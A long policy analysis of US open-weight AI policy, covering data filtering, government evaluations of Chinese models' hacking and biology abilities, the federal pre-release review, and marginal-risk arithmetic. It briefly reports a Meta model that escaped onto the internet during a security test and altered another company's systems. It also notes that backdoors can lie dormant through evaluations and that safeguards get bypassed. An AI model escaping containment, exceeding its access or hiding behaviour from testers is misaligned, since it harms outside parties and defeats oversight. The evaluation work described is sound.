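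Filtering may work less well for hacking. In November 2026, Colville reported in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that the Chinese company Moonshot had removed dangerous cyber data from a model that still came within a few points of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cyber benchmark. A plausible explanation is that a good hacker mostly needs to be a good programmer. OpenAI's test supports this, because gpt-oss failed at hacking mainly because of general weaknesses rather than a lack of specialist knowledge. A developer cannot remove programming from the training data without ruining the model for ordinary customers.

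In biology, a developer can separate out the dangerous material more easily, but a user can supply some of it again. Hopkins had already warned that if dangerous data are public, someone could later train an open model on them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned in 2026 that increasingly capable open models could help users exploit public information to develop biological weapons, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so Amodei has a commercial interest in the argument, but it identifies a real limit on filtering. A model that reasons well might be able to use documents it has never seen before. Evaluators would need to give a filtered model such documents during testing, as well as checking what it remembers.

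### What federal evaluators have tested

CAISI has published several evaluations of Chinese open-weight models since the White House told it to examine foreign systems. The first, in September 2025, covered three DeepSeek models: R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. According to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*, CAISI compared them with four American models, including gpt-oss, on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind the American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. These findings were useful to companies choosing a model, but R1 had already been available since January.

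CAISI later evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and found that it was the most capable Chinese model when it was released in November 2025. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and placed it about eight months behind the leading models.

CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, dated 8 July 2026, gives more detail about safeguards. Z.ai had published the weights 22 days earlier, on 16 June, and CAISI downloaded them and ran them on its own servers. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released, with hacking abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model that Anthropic had released in February.

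GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests. But when CAISI gave it ten practical tasks in developing attacks on software, without stating a malicious purpose, it never refused. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

CAISI did not measure whether those biological answers were accurate, so its report cannot show how much they would help someone make a weapon. It also did not test any version of the model with the safeguards removed, and it described its safeguard results as a lower bound on misuse. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss was more demanding in both respects, because OpenAI altered the model and then measured its knowledge. CAISI would need to run a similar test for the federal government to judge whether an open model is too dangerous to publish.

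Evaluators came closer to the right timing with Moonshot's Kimi K3. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before that deadline.

The evaluators asked K3 to attack a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. They concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it initial access.

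On a separate set of 41 tasks, K3 never developed an attack that let the attacker run code of their choice, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20. The simulated network also had no active defenders, so success there does not prove that K3 could break into a well-run company.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. The evaluators made no recommendation about whether Moonshot should publish the weights. By 13 August, MacCarthy (2026) was describing K3 as an open-weight model in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. Because Moonshot offered the model first and the weights later, there were eleven days in which a bad result could have made a difference. No American rule required that interval. K3's hosting setup limited the evaluators to a selective set of hacking tests, and UK AISI planned to test the model more fully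 once the weights were public.

Longer tests might still miss a hidden backdoor, since an attacker could leave it inactive throughout the tests. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned more generally that Chinese models may behave differently from American ones in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect.

### The federal review of frontier models

The government's separate plan to examine models before release began with an executive order on 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. In it, President Trump assigned the work to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and gave NIST, which houses CAISI, only a consulting role. The groups that had asked for a stronger testing office in 2025 therefore got a federal review led by other agencies.

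Under Trump's order, the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified assessment of their hacking abilities. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Trump specified that the section creating this voluntary review does not authorize any mandatory licence or approval for publishing a model. He did not mention open weights.

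On 4 August, officials showed the resulting framework to a group of AI companies but did not publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relied on unnamed people familiar with the meetings, officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the reviews. The framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It also states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release.

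That exclusion may not be permanent. The next day, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials had told companies they were considering extending the review to open-weight models. In late November, a White House official told Reuters that the administration strongly supported such models, but that support does not settle whether it would review them.

The company in the earlier example could therefore publish its model in June without being subject to the review as Axios described it. Even a closed model might not be covered, because the order selects models by their hacking abilities and the danger in the example is biological. The framework's undefined "national security risks" might include biological ones, but outsiders cannot check.

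The framework's secrecy drew objections from groups with very different views of open weights. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) compared the framework to a rulebook for protecting the public and complained that only technology companies knew its contents. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, which had welcomed the plan's open-weight section, filed a public-records request for the document. ARI's quoted complaint does not mention the exclusion of open models, so it is unclear from this complaint whether the group wanted them included.

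The White House has not explained the exclusion. Tech Brew suggested two likely reasons: a review of safeguards has little value if anyone can remove them, and officials want American companies to publish more open models to compete with Chinese ones. The first reason does not apply to a review of a model's abilities. OpenAI had already shown with gpt-oss that a tester can assume the safeguards will be removed and assess how dangerous the model would be without them.

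MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wanted the government to include open models in testing. He cited Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy thought it made no sense for this to exempt the newer model from the same testing. His example involves a model misbehaving in ordinary use, where safeguards still matter because most customers have no reason to remove them.

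MacCarthy was less convincing about deliberate misuse. He argued that people can strip safeguards from closed models too, so this risk is no reason to exclude open ones. But the developer of a closed model may notice the attempt and cut off the user, which the developer of an open one cannot do.

The exclusion worried some developers of open models. Nolan reported that companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model at all, and feared that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have the government's approval.

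### What should follow a bad result

The main objection to relying on evaluation is that no general federal rule requires a developer to act if CAISI finds its open model dangerous. Critics can point out that without such a requirement, even a well-run test just before release will only produce a better description of the danger.

Supporters of evaluation can reply that a government needs tests before it can write a sensible rule, because a limit set too early might block harmless models and miss dangerous ones. METR asked for measurement standards first, then tougher measures if necessary. That order was persuasive in July 2025, when the federal testing office had published little about open models.

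The reply has become less persuasive for hacking. CAISI and its British counterpart can now compare models on the same tasks, and they have shown that K3 can sometimes complete a simulated attack. Officials could at least decide what result would justify asking for a delay. The reply is still somewhat persuasive for biology, because CAISI's published report on GLM-5.2 measured the model's willingness to answer but not how useful its answers were.

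Even there, officials could set the consequence of failing a test before the test was perfected. OpenAI defined its high level as meaningful help for novices, then worked out how to test gpt-oss against it. A federal rule could require a developer to keep a model's weights private if an agreed kind of experiment shows such help. Evaluators would keep improving the experiment, and the rule would not affect models that passed.

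Proposals differ on how severe the consequences of evaluation should be. MacCarthy would ban models that fail evaluation. He argued that a ban would reach the platforms that host weights and the cloud companies that run them, even if some private copies survived. That could greatly reduce ordinary use, but a person making a pathogen might need only one surviving copy. Özcan and colleagues wanted stricter conditions as models become more capable, with the most advanced weights perhaps available only to verified users for approved purposes.

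*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposed protecting AI companies that cooperate on security from antitrust claims. In return, companies that used the protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, but only after each model passed independent risk evaluations. This would give supporters of open models more releases while still making publication depend on the evaluations, although companies could decline the offer.

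The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wanted the Commerce Department to publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of a major Chinese model release, according to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), which introduces a Chinese translation of the think tank's report. That would have been much faster than the 22 days CAISI took with GLM-5.2. Companies could decide sooner whether to use the model and how to defend themselves against it. But if the weights were already public, an assessment within 72 hours would still come too late to stop their spread.

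The government can more easily attach consequences to an evaluation when it is the buyer. NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI will support evaluations when the General Services Administration, the main federal purchasing agency, buys AI. A developer whose model failed could lose federal customers, which is close to the pressure ARI wanted to use in 2025. That pressure would matter most to American companies that sell to the government and very little to a foreign developer that does not.

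Events in China in late 2026 suggest that the prospect of a rule can affect releases. In October, China's commerce ministry proposed banning exports of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure or government networks. Ding and Anderson reported that Alibaba then introduced its latest Qwen model without publishing the weights, while Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of new models before release. The companies may also have had commercial reasons, and Moonshot's result shows that a model can remain very capable after such a reduction. Still, these developers changed their products before release, when a change can make the most difference.

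### The evidence that would decide it

The groups disagree partly about whether a test before release can find the worst a model will later be able to do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubted this in 2024, because users may discover better methods after publication. In 2025, OpenAI recorded what its own simulated attackers achieved with gpt-oss, and by late 2026 outsiders had been modifying the published model for more than a year. An independent evaluator could now run the most capable modified versions on the same tests, with current tools, and see whether any did much better than OpenAI's worst case.

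If none did, and the same held for several other open models, MIRI's objection would be much weaker, and evaluators could treat a good worst-case test as a reasonable basis for publishing a model. If outsiders often went far beyond the predicted limit, even supporters of evaluation would have reason to demand a large safety margin or to keep the most capable models closed.

They also disagree about whether developers will act on a bad result unless a law requires it. The release of gpt-oss does not settle this, because OpenAI's result allowed the release it already wanted. A better test would be a company that had announced an open release and then learned from outside evaluators that its model gave novices serious help with biological weapons. Voluntary evaluation would look much stronger if several companies in that position kept their weights private, but one company publishing anyway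 would be enough to make the critics' case for a binding rule.

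## Whether American open models add risk when Chinese ones exist

A company that learns its open model is dangerous might publish it anyway, reasoning that a Chinese company will soon publish something similar. Supporters of the White House's section on open models can similarly argue that if dangerous abilities will become public whatever America does, an American release adds little risk, and America gains by being the supplier.

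This argument holds only if America gains when people use its open models and publishing them adds little risk. Someone can accept the first claim without accepting the second. The Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank, wrote in its commentary on the plan that the administration was accepting extra risk in exchange for faster AI adoption and a greater ability to compete with China.

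### The case for American open models

The White House gave only a few sentences to its premise that the world's standard open models should be American. Nathan Lambert argued for it at length in *Towards American Truly Open Models*, published in Interconnects on 4 August 2025.

Lambert began his argument with academic researchers, who tend to pick the best open models available. In 2025 the most exciting method was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics. Researchers mostly used Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, for this work because it was good at mathematics and code. Lambert argued that the developer of a widely shared technology gains attention and soft power, and that America had built its lead in AI by sharing research openly.

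He supported this with figures from Hugging Face. Users had downloaded Meta's Llama 2 models about 60 million times, compared with 10 million for early Qwen models. By August 2025 the leading American and Chinese models had each reached about 300 million downloads, and the Chinese total was growing faster. More than 40 per cent of the new modified language models each month were based on Qwen, while Llama's share had fallen from nearly half in autumn 2024 to 15 per cent. Downloads are a rough measure of use, since one company may download a model repeatedly for testing while another serves thousands of customers from a single copy. But the figures for modified models also show a shift towards Chinese models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) later measured the adoption of about 1,500 open models.

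Lambert wanted America to maintain at least one laboratory that focuses on open models and has 10,000 or more of the most advanced chips. He thought the same money spread over many small projects would not train a leading model. This is also a friendly criticism of the plan. In Interconnects he had welcomed its support for the NAIRR but pointed out that the programme gives many users small amounts of computing power.

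Estimates of the cost of competing vary widely. In July 2025, ChinaTalk's *Trump's AI Action Plan* suggested that the government might have to invest hundreds of millions of dollars in nonprofits such as Ai2, unless American companies found a business reason to publish their best models or the government required them to. Fourteen months later, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) asked for tens of billions. The government would promise in advance to pay developers whose open models met set criteria for performance and safety. The Institute for Progress similarly wanted its prizes to depend on a test.

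Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) explains why other countries might choose Chinese models. A government that worries about its sovereignty may not want to depend on a contract with an American company for a vital technology. It can run Qwen or DeepSeek on its own servers, inspect how the model behaves and change it. The think tank thought American open models could give countries like the United Kingdom the same control without upsetting their closest ally. But it noted that the White House's plan to export the full AI stack would tie allies to American suppliers.

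These aims are in tension. Open weights appeal to foreign governments because the US can't switch them off, so America would gain less control from an open model than from a closed service. It might still gain influence through the tools and habits that develop around the model, which is the benefit Lambert described. A government that mainly wants independence may not care much whether the weights are American or Chinese.

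### A calculation of marginal risk

NTIA uses "marginal risk" to mean the risk that a release adds beyond what is already available. The idea also applies to models that are about to become available. The following example uses invented numbers.

Suppose an American company could publish a model in January that helps criminals break into hospital networks, and no existing open model can do this. A Chinese company will publish an equally capable model in July, whatever the American company does. Hospitals need 24 months from January to repair the weaknesses. Criminals would have such a model for 24 months before the repairs are finished if the American company publishes, and for 18 months if it doesn't, so the American release adds six months of exposure.

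If the attacks cost hospitals $10 million a month, total damage is $240 million with the American release and $180 million without it. The release therefore adds $60 million in damage, so a critic would be exaggerating to blame the company for all $240 million, and a supporter would be wrong to say the release made no difference.

By the same reasoning, Chinese open models reduce many of the benefits of releasing American ones. A hospital that wants an open model to look for weaknesses in its own systems could wait six months and use the Chinese equivalent. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents in 2026. The exceptions are benefits that depend on a model being American, such as influence abroad or the confidence of customers who distrust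 Chinese software.

The calculation also gives every month equal weight, although the first months are probably the most damaging because defenders have had no time to prepare. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous models, told The Next Web that hospitals cannot change their tactics in a week, as ransomware gangs can.

The result depends mostly on when the Chinese model would have appeared if the American company had kept its weights private. The table varies that assumed date and holds the time hospitals need fixed at 24 months.

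| Illustrative assumption | Chinese release if the American weights stay private | Chinese release if the American company publishes | Exposure added by the American release |
|---|---|---|---|
| An equally capable Chinese model is already public | Before January | Before January | None |
| Chinese developers work independently | Month 6 | Month 6 | 6 months |
| Chinese developers learn from the American release | Month 10 | Month 6 | 10 months |
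| No Chinese developer publishes such a model in time to matter | After month 24 | After month 24 | 24 months |

A Chinese model could follow an American one by six months whether its developers worked independently or learned from the American release. If they learned from it and would have needed ten months on their own, the American company added ten months of exposure, four more than the observed gap.

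The American release could also speed up the next Chinese model. Suppose the Chinese company learns enough from it to publish a much more dangerous successor in month 14 instead of month 18. If each month of public access to the successor does five times as much damage as a month of access to the original, those four extra months do as much damage as 20 months of the original. That is twice the ten already counted, so most of the harm would come from the Chinese successor.

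### How far behind open models are

Two organizations have measured the lag between closed and open models, and their measurements provide a rough replacement for the invented figure of six months.

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were an average of about four months behind the best closed ones. The average gap was 8 points on the index they used, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open model published by then and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. When they required the open model's score to be strictly higher than the older closed model's, the gap grew to six months.

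Both figures may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. Developers of closed models also do not always release their most capable models, so the real frontier may be further ahead.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the two Chinese models it tested, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were four to seven months behind the leading closed models at hacking. Open models released between January and September 2025 had been six to ten months behind.

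GLM-5.2 set both ends of that range. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek's model was five months behind on the short tasks. In the simulated attack, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best closed model even when it was new. AISI considered the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it had few of them, and it did not try to get the most out of the open models. It also warned that the results do not predict whether open models will match the large jump in hacking ability by two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in April 2026.

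Epoch's estimate of a four-month gap mostly supports those who favor publishing weights. If an American company released the weights of its best model on the first day, everyone would have those abilities only about four months before an open model matched them. AISI's upper estimate of seven months supports the critics, because a release would give up a longer lead in a field where time matters. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a similar estimate from October 2026, which put the best open model six to seven months behind on cyber abilities. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

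A short lag can also support the critics. AISI described the gap as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. If defenders have only four months, an American company that immediately publishes its best model takes away all four. The danger is practical, since Epoch reported in late October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 for each of six releases.

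Neither estimate measures what would have happened without American releases. Both compare open models with closed ones, not Chinese developers with American ones, although Hedlin noted in September 2026 that most of the capable open models were Chinese. AISI's figure does not cover biology, where the argument about proliferation is strongest, and Epoch's general index is a poor measure of any particular dangerous ability.

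They are also the wrong comparison for an American company that plans to publish a model weaker than its best. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored about 141 on Epoch's index. Eleven days earlier, Alibaba had published a Qwen model that scored about 146. The uncertainty ranges overlap, but gpt-oss probably added little to the general abilities that people could already download. OpenAI's own tests suggest it may still have added something in biology.

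This creates a problem for the strategic case for American open models. A model weaker than the Chinese ones adds little danger but gives customers little reason to switch. A clearly stronger model might win them over, but it also gives attackers new capabilities. The Manhattan Institute argued that only a "narrow" zone exists in which a model is strong enough to beat Chinese alternatives and safe enough to publish. Developers could widen it by competing on qualities that don't help attackers much, such as reliability, clear licences and low running costs on small machines.

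### What Chinese developers learn from American releases

Two days after the plan's publication, Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) described concern among some administration officials that China was benefiting from knowledge America shared. Policymakers had already criticized Meta after reports that Chinese researchers had built military applications with Llama.

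The Llama reports show that a rival can use an American model, but not that doing so made Chinese models arrive sooner. A developer could speed up its work by studying an American model's design, starting from its weights, or training a new model on its outputs, which is called distillation. The help is probably greatest when the American model is well ahead. By the time OpenAI released gpt-oss, Chinese companies had strong open models of their own. By 2026, Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, had built one of its models on Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

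Keeping weights private does not stop distillation, because a rival can collect outputs through a closed model's API. In April 2026, OSTP director Michael Kratsios accused China of stealing American laboratories' intellectual property on an "industrial scale", according to Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. A defender of open release can therefore argue that Chinese developers already learn from America's best models. Distillation also makes the measured lags harder to interpret, since Chinese companies may be only a few months behind partly because they have copied closed American models.

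Publishing the weights would still make distillation easier, because someone who has them can generate as many outputs as their computers allow. The Manhattan Institute gave fear of distillation as one reason American laboratories do not publish even their older models. The 32 signatories of the industry letter in favour of open weights, including OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia, were less worried about distillation. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reported that they called it a widely used technique and wanted targeted legal remedies for unlawful copying, with no sweeping restrictions.

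Counting months of public exposure also misses one kind of harm. In a 2026 statement on open weights, Anthropic wrote that its main worry was powerful AI in the hands of authoritarian states, and that the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for the Chinese army. Nobody would ever download such a model, so for someone with this worry, an American release matters mainly because of what Chinese developers can learn from it. An equally capable Chinese open model is reassuring only if those developers have nothing left to learn from the American one.

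### Where the customers go

Mowshowitz warned that small firms encouraged to adopt open models might later switch to Chinese ones. Figures from 2026 make this plausible. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) summarizes what two House committees reported in November about American companies' use of Chinese models. In August, 60 per cent of the American requests sent through OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter's customers are not typical of all businesses, and its records omit companies that run models on their own machines.

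Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere told the committees that they choose models by performance, cost, speed and flexibility. American models could cost up to 30 times as much as Chinese ones per token (the unit of text that providers charge for) when companies bought access through an API. A firm that chooses this way will leave an American open model as readily as a closed one if a Chinese competitor is better or cheaper. This does not show that firms started with American open models and then switched. Lambert had reported in July 2025 that startups were already mostly using Qwen, so many of them were not in the habit of using American open models.

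Uren drew the opposite conclusion to Mowshowitz and wanted America to build its own open models, arguing that firms without a good American one will keep turning to China. Both could be right about different firms. An American open model may win back a company that already uses Kimi, while promoting open models in general may push a satisfied OpenAI customer towards Kimi. The plan's fifth action does not limit NTIA to promoting American models.

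### Whether the two countries could agree

The claim that China will publish anyway is a prediction about Chinese policy, which American diplomacy might change. MIRI staff proposed a treaty that would limit training in both countries. If China agreed to keep the most dangerous weights private and kept its word, an American company's release would add much more risk, because the company could no longer expect a Chinese substitute within six months.

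On 24 September 2026, the day a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping began in Washington, Hedlin argued that American open models would make an agreement easier to reach. If both countries had leading open models, he wrote, each would give up something comparable by accepting safety standards. If America had none, China might see American proposals as an attempt to cripple a competitor. He also hoped that American researchers would find safeguards that users cannot remove and share them with China, as the United States once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

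His point about credibility is reasonable, but America has other things to offer, including limits on its closed models. The extra exposure from American releases would begin before any agreement and could not be reversed if the talks failed. America can share safeguards without sharing dangerous weights, so the nuclear comparison supports American safety research more clearly than it supports American releases.

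Chinese companies may hold back some models even without an agreement, as Alibaba did with its latest Qwen model after the commerce ministry proposed its export ban. If other Chinese companies did the same with their most capable models, an American company that published a similar one would add years of exposure rather than the six months it might have expected.

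## What the endorsement has changed in practice

American open models can add risk only if American companies release them, so it matters whether the White House's endorsement led to any releases. The Center for AI Safety was fairly relaxed about the endorsement in July 2025 because the five actions attached to it were mild. A critic could agree that they were mild and still fear that companies might take the announcement itself as encouragement to publish more dangerous models. By late 2026, both judgements could be checked against what had happened, although there is less evidence about the announcement's effect because companies rarely explain in full why they publish a model.

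### The five actions

The most complete public account is *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) by the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, which checked progress on all 103 of the plan's recommendations as of 27 August 2026. It counted seven with a finished administrative output, 54 that agencies had partly carried out, nine still in progress and 33 that it could not verify from public information. These categories mostly measure paperwork, and the Wilson Center noted that its evidence was strongest where a department could satisfy a recommendation by issuing a document.

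The plan's first action was to improve the financial market for compute. The audit found that the government had created neither a spot nor a forward market. Private companies had come closer. In August 2026 the exchange operator CME Group (2026) announced two futures contracts based on the hourly cost of renting Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips. Trading would begin on 5 October if regulators allowed it, and each contract would represent a month's rent.

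Suppose a university laboratory expects to rent one chip for 720 hours next April, and the price today is $2 an hour. It buys a contract at that price. If rents rise to $3, the laboratory pays $720 more for the chip and receives about $720 from the contract. If rents fall to $1, it saves $720 on rent and loses the same amount on the contract. Either way it can plan on spending about $1,440.

However, the contract pays out money, not chips, so it would not help a laboratory that cannot find a provider willing to rent it chips without a long commitment.

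The clearest documented link between the plan's open-weight section and a later federal step comes from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees American futures exchanges. Its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) cites the plan's recommendation on compute. The plan's text in AGORA had named NIST, OSTP and the NAIRR pilot for this work, not the CFTC. The link is also weaker than the citation suggests, because an exchange had just announced a new kind of contract and the CFTC would have had reason to ask about it without the plan.

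An exchange may list only contracts that traders cannot easily manipulate, and the CFTC doubted that compute was ready. Buyers and sellers mostly agree prices in private, so there is little public data for calculating an index. Prices differ greatly between providers, regions and types of contract, and a few dominant companies might be able to move them. On 21 August the commission opened a 60-day comment period, which would end about two weeks after CME's intended launch. Campbell reported in *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* that CME would not have approval by early October. On 23 October, CME's chief executive was still hoping for approval "sooner rather than later" (Basar, 2026, *CME on Track for Record Year*).

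There are more reported results for the second action, which was to give researchers more private-sector computing through the NAIRR pilot. The National Science Foundation reported that the programme had supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, with resources from 13 federal agencies and 28 private contributors. These totals include work from before the plan appeared, so they do not show how much the plan added. They also do not separate researchers who used open models from those who used closed ones. The Wilson Center gave no dollar figure for the NAIRR, though it reported $380 million from the foundation for a separate network of remotely programmable laboratories.

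Its published account does not mention the other three actions: a permanent NAIRR operation, a new research and development strategy, and NTIA's meetings for smaller businesses. They may be among the 33 recommendations it could not verify, which it did not list. The agencies may or may not have acted on them. The omission matters most for NTIA's meetings, the only action specifically about open models.

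Judging by this record, the groups that considered the actions modest were right. The best-documented results are help for academic researchers and a consultation about futures contracts, and neither gives a company much reason to publish a dangerous model.

Those groups had also hoped to benefit from other parts of the plan, with mixed results so far. CAISI has published several evaluations of Chinese open-weight models, but the Wilson Center found no public record of how agencies use them. On biosecurity, a 2024 framework already requires recipients of federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that attest to screening. The Wilson Center found no new government-wide version with the enforcement the plan had called for, and no system convened by OSTP for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers. Some of this work may not be public, but a group that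 tolerated the open-weight section because it welcomed DNA screening could not yet point to stronger screening.

### The legislative framework of March 2026

The White House also gave open models less prominence in what it asked of others. At an international meeting in 2025, OSTP director Michael Kratsios linked them to sovereignty, privacy and customization. At a January hearing on carrying out the plan, the House Science Committee (2026) asked him which of the plan's recommendations mattered most. According to the Wilson Center's summary of his testimony, he reduced the plan to three priorities: removing barriers to innovation, securing energy dominance and exporting American technology.

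On 20 March the White House (2026) published its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, a short list of laws it wanted Congress to pass. Its seven parts cover subjects from children's safety to state regulation, but don't mention open-source or open-weight models. It proposes grants, tax incentives and technical help so that small businesses can use AI, much as the plan's fifth action did, but without favouring open models. That is closer to what Mowshowitz wanted in 2025.

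The White House wanted Congress to stop states from penalizing developers "for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models", a clause that would still matter a great deal to developers of open models. *Understanding America’s AI Action Plan, Part II* (Tree of Woe, 2026), a commentary by a pseudonymous writer who runs an open-weight model at home, compares this to the law that protects social media companies from liability for what users post. On that reading, a developer would not be liable for a weapon that someone designed with its published model.

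The comparison goes somewhat too far, because the clause would restrict states but leave Congress free to impose federal liability. The White House also wanted states to be able to keep enforcing general laws against AI developers, such as fraud and consumer protection laws, so the protection might have limits that only a statute or a court could settle. But the clause would help an open developer more than a closed one, because a closed developer can already limit its liability by cutting off criminal customers.

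The framework would also bar states from regulating AI development, so it could override laws like New York's RAISE Act, which the Future of Life Institute had supported as a limit on dangerous releases. AGORA still listed the framework as a proposal in July 2026. If Congress enacted it as written, it would probably do more for open release than all five of the plan's actions, although the White House did not present it as a policy on open models.

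### American releases after July 2025

OpenAI had decided to release gpt-oss before the plan appeared, although it published the models within two weeks afterward. Two weeks would have been too short to train them and run the tests that Wallace and colleagues described. The endorsement may have made the company more comfortable with its decision, but the timing is not evidence of that.

By November 2025, the ATOM Project, Lambert's campaign for American open models, counted roughly 20 laboratories releasing high-quality open models in the United States and about the same number in China. It added that many of the American models were smaller and had more restrictive licences, so they had much less influence.

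The difference in size remained in the summer of 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, the July–August issue of its newsletter, described most of America's frontier models as closed and many of the best Chinese ones as open. Around the same time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly met several laboratories to discuss how American open models could catch up with China's. That report is not an official account. It comes from a post by Andrew Curran, who writes about AI, which Mowshowitz quoted in *AI #179 Part 2*. If it is accurate, the administration did not think its endorsement had been enough.

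In the first year, the government's encouragement had not led American companies to publish their most capable models, as critics had feared it would. The result is also disappointing for supporters who wanted America to supply the world's leading open models. The announcement may still have had some effect. Some of the smaller American models might never have appeared without it, and a company planning a stronger one in 2027 may feel freer to publish. A better sign of influence would be a company reversing a decision to keep a model closed and giving the policy as a reason. Public praise for the plan would be weak evidence by itself, because companies have good reason to flatter an administration that can help or hurt them.

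Commercial interests could also explain companies' support for open models without the plan. A company that sells chips or cloud services gains when the models that run on them, which economists call complements, are cheap and plentiful. Mowshowitz argued that companies like Nvidia and Microsoft support open models largely for this reason. He pointed out that neither was offering to open its own most valuable software.

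### The open letter of July 2026

On 24 July 2026, a year after the plan, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to share an open letter endorsing open AI models, according to The National's *Nvidia, Microsoft and IBM among companies endorsing open AI models* (2026). The letter had 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face and Mozilla. It had 235 by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), and more than 270 a day later, according to the page for Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). OpenAI, Google and SpaceX had signed by then, but Anthropic had not.

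The signatories asked policymakers to expand compute for startups and researchers, to invest public money in shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". The request for compute closely resembles what the White House had promised in 2025. Yet Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the letter as first published, does not mention the AI Action Plan, and neither does Microsoft's later copy. The omission is strange if the companies thought the plan had settled the government's position in their favour.

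The tech leaders who signed a letter supporting open-source AI had reasons to doubt that the endorsement had ruled out restrictions. Semafor's *Tech leaders back open-source AI* (2026) described the letter as an attempt to head off possible restrictions while the White House debated how to respond to advanced Chinese models. Officials were reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. In June, the administration had also used export controls to temporarily limit foreigners' access to a closed Anthropic model after some of Anthropic's partners found ways around its safeguards. If officials apply the same standard to an equally capable open model, it would fail immediately, because anyone can remove its safeguards. Whitford and Dress (2026), in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan*, wrote that the White House's security measures had "veered" from the plan and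 left the market uncertain.

A company deciding in mid-2026 whether to publish a powerful model would therefore have seen both the endorsement and signs that officials might intervene. This makes it less likely that the plan's July 2025 section on open-weight models gave developers a lasting sense of permission. The reason for caution came more from what the government did later than from any limit in the section itself.

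The signatories conceded more about risk than the White House had. They wrote that developers lose control of weights after release, and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They did not ask for every model to be open, and expected customers to reserve frontier models for the hardest problems. They answered the risk by arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that many outside researchers will find flaws a single company would miss.

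They wanted protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That standard is compatible with what METR or IAPS wanted if a test before release can demonstrate a harm, but if only an actual attack counts, any restriction on an open model would come too late.

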